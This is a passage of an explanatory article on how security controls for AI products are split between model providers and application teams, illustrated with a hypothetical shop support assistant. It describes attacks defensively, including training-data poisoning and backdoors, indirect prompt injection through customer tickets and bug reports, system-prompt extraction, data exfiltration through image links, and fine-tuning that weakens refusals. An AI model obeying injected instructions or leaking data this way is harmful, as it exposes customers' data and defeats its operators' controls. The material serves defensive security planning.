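# Dividing AI security controls between model providers and application teams

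## The stages of an AI system and the parties that control them

AI security means keeping attackers from stealing, disabling or manipulating AI systems. Many AI products run on a general-purpose model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can write text, answer questions or operate other software. Few organisations train their own. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The rest build their products on another company's model, and several organisations then share the job of securing each product.

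How model providers and application teams divide security controls depends on what each can access. A control is a measure that prevents an attack, detects it or limits its damage, and an organisation can apply one only to something it can change or inspect. For example, a company that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it, and the company that trained the model usually knows nothing about a customer database that an application team connects to it. A sensible division of the work therefore starts with a list of the system's parts, the stage that produces each part, and the people who can alter it.

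### The parties

The model provider trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. A platform provider hosts models or agent software for others to build on. An agent is a system in which a model's output triggers actions without a person approving each one. The application team builds a product on a model that someone else trained.

Published guidance uses other names for these parties. *Risks*, the list of threats in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), separates "Model Creators" from the "Model Consumers" who build products on their models. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes producers of AI models, producers of AI systems that use those models, and acquirers of those systems. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, lists five groups: developers, system operators, data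 custodians (who control the permissions and integrity of data), end-users and affected entities. It allows one organisation to hold several of these roles.

These schemes define the roles differently. ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, so a team that wraps a rented model in its own software is a developer under ETSI's standard but a Model Consumer in Google's list. In a contract, "the developer" could therefore mean either the company that supplies the model or the one that builds the application. None of the three schemes has a separate name for the platform provider, although ETSI's system operators include businesses that deploy AI for others under contract.

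### From data to operation

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a text-based AI system into 32 stages. A new stage begins wherever the likely attackers, the exposed artefacts or the means of reaching them change. Six broader stages are enough for splitting work between organisations. The upstream stages, before the application team receives the model, are data collection, training, post-training and distribution. Integration and operation together make up the deployment stage. In practice the stages overlap, and a model may go back through several of them.

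During data collection, the provider builds the training dataset. It copies material from public websites and other sources, removes duplicates and errors, adds labels, and sometimes adds synthetic data generated by another model. The provider's data staff and labelling contractors can change the dataset directly, and outsiders can change it indirectly. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the page before the provider downloads it. Training datasets are too large to check by eye. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text.

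Training turns the dataset into weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The provider's engineers control the weights and the checkpoints (copies saved during training). Developers of machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch also have some influence, because their code runs during training. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* recommends treating a model as a program, not a data file, because nobody can work out its behaviour by reading that many numbers. A recipient can run and test the weights, but cannot find what somebody may have planted in them by reading them.

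The raw model that comes out of training continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Other people then compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns their preferences, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that score well. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. The artefacts are the adjusted weights, the example answers, the preference rankings and the reward model. Batzolis and colleagues treat imitation and preference training separately because different insiders can corrupt them, such as a data curator who slips in bad examples or a hired evaluator who falsifies rankings. They also place compression at about this point, and warn that a model can look harmless at full numerical precision but behave differently once compressed. A safety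 test of the original therefore does not cover the compressed copy.

In the packaging and distribution stage, the provider combines the weights and the model's design into a model file. It may publish the file on a hub such as Hugging Face, or keep it on a server and sell access through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. The provider normally controls the file, but a hub operator or cloud host also holds it, and an attacker who breaks into either one's systems could replace it. A cryptographic signature lets the recipient detect the replacement. According to Batzolis and colleagues, many models circulate without any such check because there are no widely adopted standards. Updates are distributed the same way, often without manual review.

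The application team takes over at integration. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each user's message. It may build a retrieval index, a searchable store from which the software picks passages to add to the model's input. It may also connect tools, which are functions the model's output can trigger, such as sending an email, and decide what permissions each tool has. The team controls all of these except the text in the index, which comes from whoever wrote the source documents. The *AI Security Overview* from OWASP, a security non-profit, points out that an attacker doesn't need to be able to query the system, only to get a document into the collection. The index also rarely enforces the access rights each document had where it was originally stored, so the model may retrieve a file that the user has no right to see.

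The operation stage produces logs, stored conversations, user ratings and alerts. The application team controls its own copies, but the supplier of a hosted model may keep separate logs of the same traffic. Ratings can also be added to a later training dataset, and Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile feedback can reach the next version of the model this way. Operation also includes retirement, because a product that nobody uses any more may still have working API keys.

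### Three ways of obtaining a model

How much of this chain an application team holds depends on how it gets its model. OWASP describes three arrangements:

- With a hosted model, the supplier runs the model and its servers. The customer answers for the application, the prompts, the retrieved data, user identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring.
- A team that runs an externally sourced model on its own machines also answers for choosing the model, verifying the file, hardening and isolating the servers, patching, and capacity.
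- A team that trains or adapts a model takes on the training data, the training pipeline, the evaluation and the decision to release as well.

Fine-tuning a hosted model means training it further on the customer's examples while the supplier keeps running it. It falls between hosting and training, and the customer and supplier share responsibility. Each step down the list adds duties to the earlier ones, so a company that trains its own model still has to look after prompts, permissions and monitoring.

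Few products use the same arrangement for every component. OWASP gives the example of a single request that passes through three models: a general-purpose one that a supplier hosts, a classifier that runs on the company's own servers, and an embedding model (one that turns text into numbers for searching) that has had extra training. It advises recording responsibility for each component instead of putting one label on the whole product. This involves drawing the flow of data, instructions and actions, listing the artefacts at each step, and writing an owner or supplier next to each one. Knowing who trains the model and who runs it is enough to fill in most entries, but these facts can be hard to establish. OWASP notes that when a vendor offers a "private instance", the phrase may refer only to the API, while the model itself runs on the vendor's own cluster.

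### An invented example: a shop's support assistant

A hypothetical online shop adds a support assistant to its website, using a hosted model that it rents. The assistant retrieves passages from the shop's help pages and past customer tickets, and it reads the order database. It can also issue refunds and send email without an employee's approval, which makes it an agent.

| Artefact | Who can normally change it | Who else can influence it |
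|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Model provider | Authors of web pages in the training data |
| Model version behind the API | Model provider; the shop chooses among the versions on offer | |
| System prompt | Application team | |
| Help pages | The shop's support writers | |
| Customer tickets | Support staff | Anyone who can write to support |
| Retrieval index | Application team | Authors of help pages and tickets |
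| Order database | The shop's order system and staff | Customers, through names, addresses and delivery notes |
| Refund and email permissions | Application team | |
| Code that handles the model's output | Application team | |
| Logs | Application team; the model provider may hold its own | Customers, through what they type |

The application team can change five of the ten artefacts, and colleagues elsewhere in the shop can change three more. None of these eight gives the shop access to the model's weights. Support staff treat the tickets as correspondence, but any ticket may end up in the model's input while the assistant is serving somebody else. A hosted model needs its input in clear text, so any order details in a request leave the shop's systems in readable form.

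### The attacks

NIST sorts attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls: the training data, the model, the material the model reads while running, or only the queries sent to it.

An attacker who controls training data can carry out data poisoning, which means planting or altering data so that the trained model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. To exploit a backdoor made this way, the attacker has to plant it through the data and then supply the trigger. Controlling the model is more direct, because an attacker can publish a doctored model and wait for others to build on it.

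To carry out an indirect prompt injection, an attacker needs to control only something the model reads, such as an email, a web page or, in the shop's case, a ticket. The attacker hides instructions in it, and the model follows them. In direct prompt injection, a user's own input makes the model depart from its instructions. A jailbreak is a direct injection that defeats the model's safety training. Both attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The user is the attacker in a direct injection but is often the victim of an indirect one.

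Other attacks require only the ability to send inputs. Evasion means altering input data slightly, without adding instructions, so that a model reaches the wrong conclusion, as when a spammer adds words to get a message past a filter. Model extraction means using a model's answers to many queries to learn its parameters or copy its behaviour. Data disclosure is any case in which the model reveals training data, its system prompt, retrieved documents or another person's information. NIST reports research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 percent of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Resource exhaustion means sending so many requests, or requests that need so much computation, that the service slows down, stops or runs up a large bill.

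Unsafe output handling is a weakness in the application around the model. It occurs when the application passes the model's output to a browser, a database or another program without checking it. For example, a manipulated model might write a link to an image on an attacker's server and include a customer's address in the link. A browser that displays the answer will fetch the image and send the address to the attacker, even if the user clicks nothing.

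### Where a weakness begins and where someone can act on it

An attack can involve three different stages: the one that introduces the weakness, the one at which an attacker exploits it, and the one at which somebody can do something about it. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* traces each of its risks in this way. (Its middle term is "exposed", which also covers the places where a defender could notice the problem.)

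For some attacks, the weakness enters, causes harm and is mitigated at nearly the same stage. Flooding a model with requests mostly exploits the application's failure to limit them, and Google's map places the remedy in the application too. With data poisoning, these stages are much further apart. The weakness enters with the data, Google places proactive mitigation early in development, and customers may encounter the bad behaviour long afterwards in somebody else's product. Evasion exploits a property inherent in models, and the map places its mitigation in training and evaluation. Prompt injection is also inherent in the model, but the map lists work for both sides, with training by whoever builds the model and filtering of inputs and outputs around it. The map does not show how well a remedy works. NIST describes many defences in this field as empirical, meaning that they are adopted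 because they seem to help and that new techniques may defeat them.

The distinction helps divide the work of defending the shop against a hostile ticket. The model was already unable to separate instructions from data when the shop adopted it. The attacker exploits this weakness when the assistant retrieves the ticket, and the damage happens at the refund tool. Only the provider can train the model to resist such instructions, but the shop can keep tickets out of the index or cap refunds.

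"Mitigation" thus covers both removing a weakness and limiting the harm it causes, and different companies may do each. This is true even of data poisoning. The shop cannot clean a dataset it has never seen, but it can still follow NIST's advice to treat the model as an untrusted component, and design the application so that attacker-controlled output does less harm.

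## Which attacks can be controlled at which stage

Different companies may need to deal with attacks that share a name, such as poisoning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven things that an attacker can poison, including pretraining data, document collections used for retrieval, tool descriptions and monitoring logs. The model provider holds the pretraining data, but the application team usually holds the documents, tool descriptions and logs.

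The attacker's goal does not determine which company has to act, either. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), classifies both data poisoning and prompt injection as attacks on availability, meaning whether a system works, and on integrity, meaning whether it works correctly. An attacker could disrupt the same assistant by corrupting a dataset a year before launch or by sending it an email today, and a different company would have to act in each case.

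### Four questions for placing an attack

Four questions give a more reliable answer:

1. Where does the harmful material enter the system?
2. Which artefact would have to change to stop it?
3. Who holds that artefact?
4. Would the change prevent the attack, or only make it rarer or less damaging?

An attacker usually writes the harmful material, but it can also be ordinary data in the wrong place, such as a confidential file in a search index. The second question often has several answers, and the last two then need answering for each artefact. To "hold" an artefact means being able to change it, so a customer who can only ask the supplier for a change does not hold it.

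For the fourth question, it helps to assume that the model does what the attacker wants and ask whether the harm still happens. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. A deterministic control, such as read-only access to a database, works the same way whatever the model produces. A probabilistic control, such as safety training or a filter that estimates whether a message is hostile, works most of the time. Only deterministic controls can pass this test, and some only limit the damage. For example, a cap on refunds holds even when the model is fully manipulated, but the attacker can still take any amount up to the cap.

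The control for an attack belongs at the stage where a change would prevent it. If no single change would prevent it, but several organisations can each reduce the risk, they have to split the work.

Suppose a customer asks the online shop's assistant about a late parcel, and the answer includes another customer's phone number from an old support ticket. No attacker is involved, and the ticket entered the index in the normal way. The provider could make such answers rarer by training the model to be more careful with phone numbers. The shop could make its retrieval code fetch only the tickets of the customer who is asking, so the model would never receive the other customer's ticket and could not repeat it. This is therefore a deployment problem, even though the provider's model wrote the answer.

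### Prevention upstream

An attacker can poison training data by polluting public web pages or altering the stored dataset, and Google adds that an insider can slip poisoned question-and-answer pairs into the tuning examples. Preventing these attacks requires cleaning the dataset or restricting access to it, and the provider controls both. The application team receives only the weights, which don't contain the poisoned data as separate examples that could be deleted. However, OWASP says that a team with the weights and the expertise can try to treat a poisoned model after training. A team that fine-tunes a model also has its own training dataset and is responsible for protecting it from poisoning.

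Attackers can tamper with a model's source through its code, its weights or the software libraries it depends on. Google gives the example of an attack on PyTorch that put a malicious package into its nightly build. The attackers used "dependency confusion", which makes an installer fetch the attacker's package instead of the intended one. The provider chooses the libraries for its training code and can verify them before they run. A customer may be unable to repair a tampered model even with full access to its weights. Google notes that a backdoor in the definition of a network's architecture can survive complete retraining.

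Tampering can also happen later, on the servers that run a finished model. Responsibility then shifts to the server's operator, which is either the supplier of a hosted model or a team that hosts its own. Critical flaws in TorchServe, a tool for serving PyTorch models, let attackers run their own code, so operators had to patch their servers. Researchers also discovered that models on Hugging Face ran on shared infrastructure, where a malicious model could tamper with any other, and the platform provider had to fix this.

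Memorised training data is the third upstream problem. A model can reproduce passages from its training data, especially rare or duplicated ones. An attacker extracts them during operation by sending queries, but the text that needs removing is in the dataset. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list several measures for the provider, including filtering out personal information, deleting duplicates and using differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the weights. At large scale, differential privacy can make a model less useful. An application team can scan answers for leaked text, but it cannot compare them with a dataset it has never seen. Even with the dataset, checking for word-for-word repetition may be insufficient, according to a study cited by Google.

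### Prevention at deployment

The application team has to fix retrieval that ignores document permissions, because the provider does not know who may read which file. Permissions also change too often to build into the model's weights, which stay the same until the next training run. A filter on the retrieval query prevents the leak completely, provided it is up to date and refuses access when it breaks. OWASP notes that deleting a source document does not automatically delete the passages copied into the index, their numerical representations or cached answers, so the assistant may go on quoting a deleted file. It also notes that if the software falls back to unfiltered or cached results when the permission check fails, an attacker can cause the failure on purpose.

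Unsafe output handling is a fault in the code between the model and whatever receives its output. The provider cannot fix it because the same text may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A database command is a good answer to a programmer's question, but it becomes an attack if an application runs it unchecked. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend letting the model propose a query while separate software checks its form and decides whether it may run. Such a check prevents attacks that use any command its rules exclude.

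Excessive tool permissions arise when the application team connects a tool, because the model has no access to email or a refund system until then. The team can prevent all misuse of a permission by removing it, but if the product needs the permission, the team can only narrow it. The tool itself also needs protection. Google warns about plugins that accept free text where they should require structured fields, or that don't check who sent a request. Attackers can exploit such plugins through prompt injection, poisoning or evasion, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not make them safe.

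Unintended agent actions can come from an attack or from an ordinary mistake, such as planning badly or misreading the surroundings. Google notes that even the spacing and order of examples in a prompt can significantly change a model's response. A better model presumably makes fewer mistakes, so the provider has some influence, but Google assigns this risk to Model Consumers alone. Under the fourth question, this may be because the application can block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve it without knowing whether a mistake or an attacker caused it. These controls limit but do not prevent harm from actions the agent may take freely.

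Resource exhaustion is also controlled mainly in the application, where the team can limit how often each user sends requests and how much work each request may cause. Some attacks use "sponge examples", inputs crafted to make a model consume as much time and energy as possible. These exploit how the model works, but Google still places the remedy in the application. The supplier of a hosted model may have its own limits, but a limit that protects the supplier's servers may still allow far more use than the shop can afford.

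### Attacks that providers and application teams both have to handle

To counter prompt injection, the provider can train the model so that attacks succeed less often, and the application team can filter the text the model receives, block some of its sources and restrict what the model can do afterwards. OWASP advises assuming that some injections will get past both the training and the filters. How much these injections matter depends on the application. In OWASP's example, a company's only worry is that its agent might leak confidential data. If the agent cannot send data to an attacker, the risk remains theoretical and the company does not need to mitigate it.

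Google's examples of evasion include stickers on a stop sign and look-alike letters from different character sets. Google's risk map places the remedy in training and evaluation, but its list of risks names both creators and consumers. An application team can test the model on the kinds of input its product receives, which the provider may never have tried.

The team can also make evasion harder to prepare. Attackers often refine an altered input by trial and error, so OWASP's *Input threats* includes measures such as limiting the rate of requests, looking for suspicious series of inputs and hiding the model's confidence scores. These do little against an attacker who can practise on the same model or a similar one. OWASP's risk analysis raises evasion mainly for classification tasks such as detecting spam or fraud. If the shop used a model to flag dishonest refund claims, customers would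 have a reason to attempt it.

Model extraction requires many queries. Google assigns this risk to consumers alone because the application should limit each user's queries. This is hard to accept for a model that a provider sells openly, because somebody who wants to copy it can avoid the shop's limits by opening an account with the provider. Each company therefore has to limit queries to the interface it runs, which slows copying but doesn't make it impossible. Whoever stores the model file has to protect it from theft separately, and Google notes that the file's size is no major obstacle to a thief.

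Responsibility for preventing data disclosure depends on where the data is. The provider is responsible for what the model memorised and the logs on its own servers, and the application team is responsible for the system prompt, the retrieved passages and its stored conversations. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that a control in one place does not cover another. For example, a defence against memorisation does not fix over-permissive retrieval. Nor does an access rule on the index protect a password in the system prompt, where the reliable fix is to leave the password out.

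### The attacks by stage

The table below applies the four questions to a team that has not trained or fine-tuned its model.

| Attack or weakness | Where the harmful material enters | What would have to change | Who holds it | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | | | | |
| Training-data poisoning | Training data | Dataset and access to it | Model provider | Prevents, if the provider finds or blocks the poison |
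| Tampering with model source | Code, libraries or weights | Development process and stored model | Model provider | Prevents |
| Memorised training data | Training data | Dataset and training method | Model provider | Prevents for deleted data; otherwise makes leaks rarer |
| **Deployment** | | | | |
| Retrieval that ignores permissions | Ordinary documents in the index | Retrieval code | Application team | Prevents |
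| Unsafe output handling | Model output | Code that receives the output | Application team | Prevents |
| Excessive tool permissions | Connection of a tool | Permissions | Application team | Prevents removed actions; limits the rest |
| Unintended agent actions | Model output | Permissions and approval steps | Application team | Prevents blocked actions; limits the rest |
| Resource exhaustion | Requests | Limits on requests and computation | Application team; supplier for its own service | Limits damage |
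| Tampering with or stealing a deployed model | Servers that run or store it | Server software and access | Whoever runs the model | Prevents known routes |
| **Split** | | | | |
| Prompt injection | User input or material the model reads | Weights | Model provider | Makes success rarer |
| | | Filters, sources, permissions | Application team | Makes success rarer and limits damage |
| Evasion | User input | Weights | Model provider | Makes success rarer |
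| | | Testing and limits on use | Application team | Exposes weaknesses and slows attackers |
| Model extraction | Queries | Limits on each interface | Provider and application team | Slows copying |
| Data disclosure | Wherever the data is stored | That store and access to it | Whoever holds the store | Prevents if the data is removed or out of reach |

A team that runs or fine-tunes a model itself takes on some of the other parties' responsibilities, but the application team always handles the controls for retrieval, output and tools.

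### Counting Google's risks and controls

Readers can check this table against Google's Secure AI Framework. For each of 15 risks, Google states whether Model Creators, Model Consumers or both can mitigate it. Google's *Controls* does the same for 16 measures for data, infrastructure, models and applications.

| | Creators alone | Consumers alone | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
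| Controls | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |

The four risks for creators alone are data poisoning, unauthorised training data, tampering with model source and excessive data handling. The five for consumers alone are denial of service, copying a model through queries, insecure integrated components, insecure model output and rogue actions. Both sides share prompt injection, evasion, theft of the model, tampering with its deployment, disclosure of sensitive data and inference of sensitive data. Inference of sensitive data occurs when a model infers something private that was not in its training data, such as a person's political affiliation from the pages they like.

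Only creators manage training data, sanitise it and apply privacy techniques to it. Only consumers control access to the application, inform users about risks, ask them to approve an agent's actions, restrict the agent's permissions and log what it does. Four of the eight shared controls are open to any consumer: handling user data properly, validating inputs, validating outputs, and adversarial training and testing. The other four apply to a consumer only if it stores models: keeping an inventory, restricting access, protecting integrity and using secure tools.

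A team on a hosted model therefore has nine controls, the five for consumers alone plus four of the shared ones. A team that stores its own model has 13. The count of nine is slightly too high, because a customer can test a hosted model with hostile inputs but usually cannot retrain it.

Google links these nine controls to ten of the 15 risks. The other five are data poisoning, unauthorised training data, source tampering, deployment tampering and theft of the model. All five concern the training data or the model itself, which a hosted-model customer does not hold, so Google's lists are consistent with the procedure on this point.

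The count is a much weaker guide to how well the nine controls work. Google links seven of them to the disclosure of sensitive data, but only one, access management for the application, to denial of service and to copying through queries. Losing one of the seven might make little difference, while losing access management would leave two risks with no control. The controls also differ in scope. Telling users about AI risks counts as one control, and so does sanitising a training dataset that may contain trillions of words, while protection against a misbehaving agent is split into three: permissions, user approval and logging.

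The total also depends on how Google defines and groups the controls. Google marks agent logging as new, so the list was presumably shorter before. It also keeps eight assurance and governance controls separate, such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and incident response. Consumers can carry out all eight, and creators can carry out seven. Including these, the hosted-model team has 17 of 24 controls.

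Google's lists of risks and controls also disagree in places. The risks list makes creators alone responsible for excessive data handling, which means collecting, keeping or sharing user data beyond what policy allows. The controls list assigns one control for this risk to both creators and consumers, and another to consumers alone. The controls list is more convincing here, since an application team that keeps conversations too long can delete them. Google's own example also supports shared responsibility, because Samsung, which used ChatGPT but did not create it, banned it after discovering that private source code had leaked through prompts.

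The two lists also disagree about insecure model output. The risks list assigns it to consumers alone and recommends validating the output. The controls list omits it from the entry for output validation and links it to adversarial training and testing, which both creators and consumers can do. The risks list assigns data poisoning and source tampering to creators alone, yet consumers who store models can also apply four of the controls against them, including checking the integrity of a downloaded file. The counts are reliable enough to show a broad pattern, but differences of one or two are not meaningful.

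### Two other ways of sorting the same ground

OWASP sorts threats by the asset under attack and where the attacker acts. Of the 18 entries in its AI security matrix, 12 cover runtime, when the system is in use, and six cover development or the supply chain. (One of the six, a general entry for development threats, is labeled as runtime, apparently by mistake.) The matrix covers poisoning more precisely than Google's list does, because it separates attacks by where the harmful material enters. It has different entries for an attacker who alters the training data, changes the model in the development environment, corrupts it at a supplier or breaks into the running system.

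Of the 18 entries, 12 are runtime attacks, but the application team can't control all of them alone. Two involve breaking into a deployed model to change or steal it, and with a hosted model the supplier has to prevent both. Two others use queries to extract information about training data. These attacks happen at runtime, but the strongest remedy is applied to the dataset. OWASP provides a separate decision tree for working out which threats a team should consider, based on who trains the model and who runs it.

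*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 publications and assigns 47 mitigation techniques to six phases: planning, system development, data engineering, model development, integration and operation. In its table, 34 of the 47 apply during operation, and 19 of those apply in no other phase. The remaining 13 apply only in earlier phases, and include recording where training data came from and limiting developers to trusted tools.

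This supports the view that most of the work happens at deployment, but less strongly than it appears to. Moia and colleagues describe the life cycle of a software company that adapts a model for its own product, so their phases show when a technique applies, not which of several companies applies it. The 19 techniques for operation alone include shielding hardware against electromagnetic leaks, which a customer renting a model over the internet cannot do. They also include "hack-back", or counterattacking an automated attacker, which counts as one technique, just as requiring human approval does.

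The grouping also makes the total for operation look larger. Sanitising, validating and encoding a model's output are three separate entries. Adversarial training, backdoor detection, retraining and several other ways of strengthening a model share one entry, which applies only during model development. Splitting that entry would raise the upstream stages' share of the total, even though the defences would be the same.

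Moia and colleagues also estimate how serious the threats are on a standard ten-point scale for software vulnerabilities. In their example of a company developing its own model, an attacker who poses as a legitimate supplier of development software scores 8.9. In another example, a hidden instruction in an email that makes an agent run malicious code scores 7.1. Stealing information from a model on a user's device by measuring physical side effects, such as power use, scores only 1.8. A single upstream threat can therefore be more serious than several at deployment.

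The scores are rough. Moia and colleagues call them their own interpretations and leave out the effect on a business, and two rating methods sometimes gave very different results. Stealing an API key to run up a victim's bill was "medium" under one method and "critical" under the other. The scores also depend on how a product is built. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 when the application relies on a cloud server and 5.0 when the model runs on the user's own device, because the attacker then needs the device itself or malware on it. A team can take its list of threats from any of these schemes, but it has to rank the threats for its own system.

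## Why application teams inherit the deployment stage

Application teams do most of their security work at the deployment stage because they have no access to the earlier stages, and few of them could afford to train a capable model. They can also change their own software faster than anyone can change a model, and only they know the context in which the model will work. A different supplier or a bigger budget could change a team's access and costs, but context would still matter to a company that owned its model outright.

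### Access

A customer of a hosted model cannot inspect the training data or change the weights. The provider also controls the filters it runs on the model's inputs and outputs. *Securing generative AI*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a health application that needs anatomical words the provider blocks. The application's team can add a stricter filter of its own but usually cannot loosen the provider's, so it would have to obtain a model some other way.

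Customers often cannot see how well the provider has done its part. OWASP notes that providers are typically not very open about their security measures. Batzolis and colleagues describe an information asymmetry in which the company accountable for the running system depends on upstream decisions that it did not make and typically cannot see. Customers can demand evidence and go elsewhere if the provider refuses, which gives them some influence but no control.

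Teams also vary in how much access they have to a model. With an open-weight model, whose provider publishes the weights for download, the team can change the model but usually cannot examine its training data.

### Context

A provider trains one model for many customers, so it cannot know which field in a shop's database is confidential, or that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's approval. AWS describes a customer-service chatbot that retrieves customers' records, including an internal fraud score that customers should not see. AWS recommends that the application team remove the score before the record reaches the model, rather than instruct the model to keep it secret.

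Only the application can verify who is making a request. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* points out that a model has no concept of access control over the data it contains or receives. Suppose a customer of the shop claims to be somebody else and asks for that person's last ten orders. AWS's remedy is for the application to send the identity from the customer's login with every request to the order system, which then returns only the logged-in customer's orders, even if the false claim fools the model.

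A team can convey its context to the model through rules in the system prompt, but those rules work only if the model follows them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider systems especially vulnerable when developers rely on the model's judgement to enforce boundaries that should be built into the architecture.

Knowing the context doesn't guarantee good controls. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two authorised break-in attempts from 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product read bug reports and proposed changes to the code. Its developers reasoned that anyone who tagged a report for the assistant had consented to everything it then did. The testers hid instructions in a report where the assistant could read them but a person viewing the page could not. The developers knew their product and its users well, but they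 still gave too much weight to approval from users who could not see what they were approving.

### Speed

An application team can withdraw a tool's permission within hours, while a fix to the model's weights has to wait for training, evaluation and a release. When a customer asks the shop to delete a ticket, the shop can remove it from its index, along with any copies, that day. But AWS says the only fully effective way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from the training data and train a new version.

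However, providers can also make changes without retraining. Researchers recovered part of OpenAI's production models for less than $20 using probabilities that the interface returned with each answer. Providers then restricted the interface features that made this possible (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, *From Models to Services*, 2026). A change like this protects every customer at once, whereas each application team has to correct its own permissions.

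Quick changes to an application also carry some risk. OWASP warns that a new prompt, tool or retrieval source can invalidate earlier test results, so a team should retest after each change. Acting quickly helps the application team mainly when it can remove something, such as a permission or a data source, because a removal is less likely to give an attacker a new way in.

### Cost

Most teams get their model from somebody else because training one is expensive. Cost doesn't explain why they then leave the weights alone, since altering an existing model can be very cheap. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment that broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten hostile examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20.

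Making a model safer is harder than breaking it, and a team that tries it also has to show that the change worked. Microsoft recommends building custom models only to organisations with deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics. For many teams, the shortage of people who can do this work is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of computing.

### The shop assistant in four arrangements

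The online shop could buy its support assistant as finished software, or build it on a hosted model, an open-weight model that it runs itself, or a model that it fine-tunes. The table shows who holds each part. The last column assumes that the shop fine-tunes a hosted model. If it fine-tunes its own copy, it also runs the servers.

| Part | Finished software | Hosted model | Self-run open-weight model | Fine-tuned hosted model |
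|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |
| Weights in use | Vendor or its model provider | Model provider | Shop, as its own copy | Shop controls the tuned version; provider stores it |
| Fine-tuning data | Vendor, if any | None | None | Shop |
| Servers that run the model | Vendor or its supplier | Model provider | Shop | Model provider |
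| Prompts, retrieval code and output handling | Vendor | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Tool permissions | Shop, within the vendor's settings | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Choice of shop data to connect | Shop | Shop | Shop | Shop |

With finished software, the vendor is the application team. Microsoft takes operational responsibility for every layer of products such as Copilot, including the model, application, plugins and safety systems. The shop still decides which data to connect and sets user roles and permissions, as far as the product allows. If the assistant leaks one customer's ticket to another, the shop can disconnect the tickets but can't correct the retrieval code. AWS advises buyers to review the vendor's design documents and request independent audit reports. Buyers should also ask whether the vendor trains on their data or shares it with other companies.

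Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished software because it requires the least responsibility and expertise. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such software, but the advice makes sense for organisations without security engineers.

When the shop builds on a hosted model, it controls everything between the customer and the model. It can filter retrieval by customer, check each request to the order system, cap refunds and inspect the output, and it is responsible for getting all of this right. AWS advises teams to assume that users can read the entire prompt. A web application firewall, which blocks known patterns of malicious code, can help against floods of requests and SQL injection, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, which arrives as ordinary language. The shop also pays for each call to the model, so a flood of messages can run up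 its bill.

The application team also becomes responsible for the servers that run the agent's tools, even though the provider runs the model. The developers of one bug-fixing assistant relied on cloud infrastructure that already hosted ordinary applications. Eykholt and colleagues used a malicious bug report to run their own commands on that infrastructure, and from there they could reach stored copies of the code users had connected to the assistant.

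Running an open-weight model on its own servers makes the shop less dependent on a provider. Customers' messages no longer leave the shop's systems in readable form, and the model stays the same until the shop replaces it. But the shop has to verify the model file, scan it for vulnerabilities and secure the servers. It also needs its own filters to replace any that the provider runs around the hosted version. OWASP adds that the largest models are typically available only from their providers, so self-hosting may mean accepting a less capable one.

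When the shop fine-tunes a model, it controls the training examples and the resulting weights, and takes on new duties for both. AWS advises classifying a fine-tuned model at the highest sensitivity level in its training data and allowing only people cleared for that level to use it. Under this rule, the shop should not train a public assistant on private tickets. AWS suggests supplying personal data through retrieval instead, which also avoids repeating the fine-tuning whenever a customer asks the shop to delete a record.

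Fine-tuning can also damage the model's safety training, even when the examples are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five ordinary datasets. They then counted how many harmful requests each version answered. In 84 of the 138, the share rose by at least ten percentage points. The type of data made a large difference:

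- General instructions with example answers did most of the damage. One such dataset, Alpaca, weakened refusals in all 21 lightly tuned versions of seven models, with a median rise of 22 points.
- Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but the maths problems raised one model's rate by 23 to 35 points.

Runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds differed by as much as 26 points, so the shop would have to test every version it trains. Its examples of good replies to customers would probably resemble the instruction data more than the maths problems, although Cao and colleagues did not test customer-service data. They found that the models' internal states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning, which suggests that a repair should aim to restore the refusals. The experiment used openly harmful requests, so it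 does not show whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to obey instructions hidden in a ticket.

An organization that fine-tunes a model takes on part of the provider's job, possibly including some of its legal duties, without seeing the original training data.

### Which published defences a customer can use

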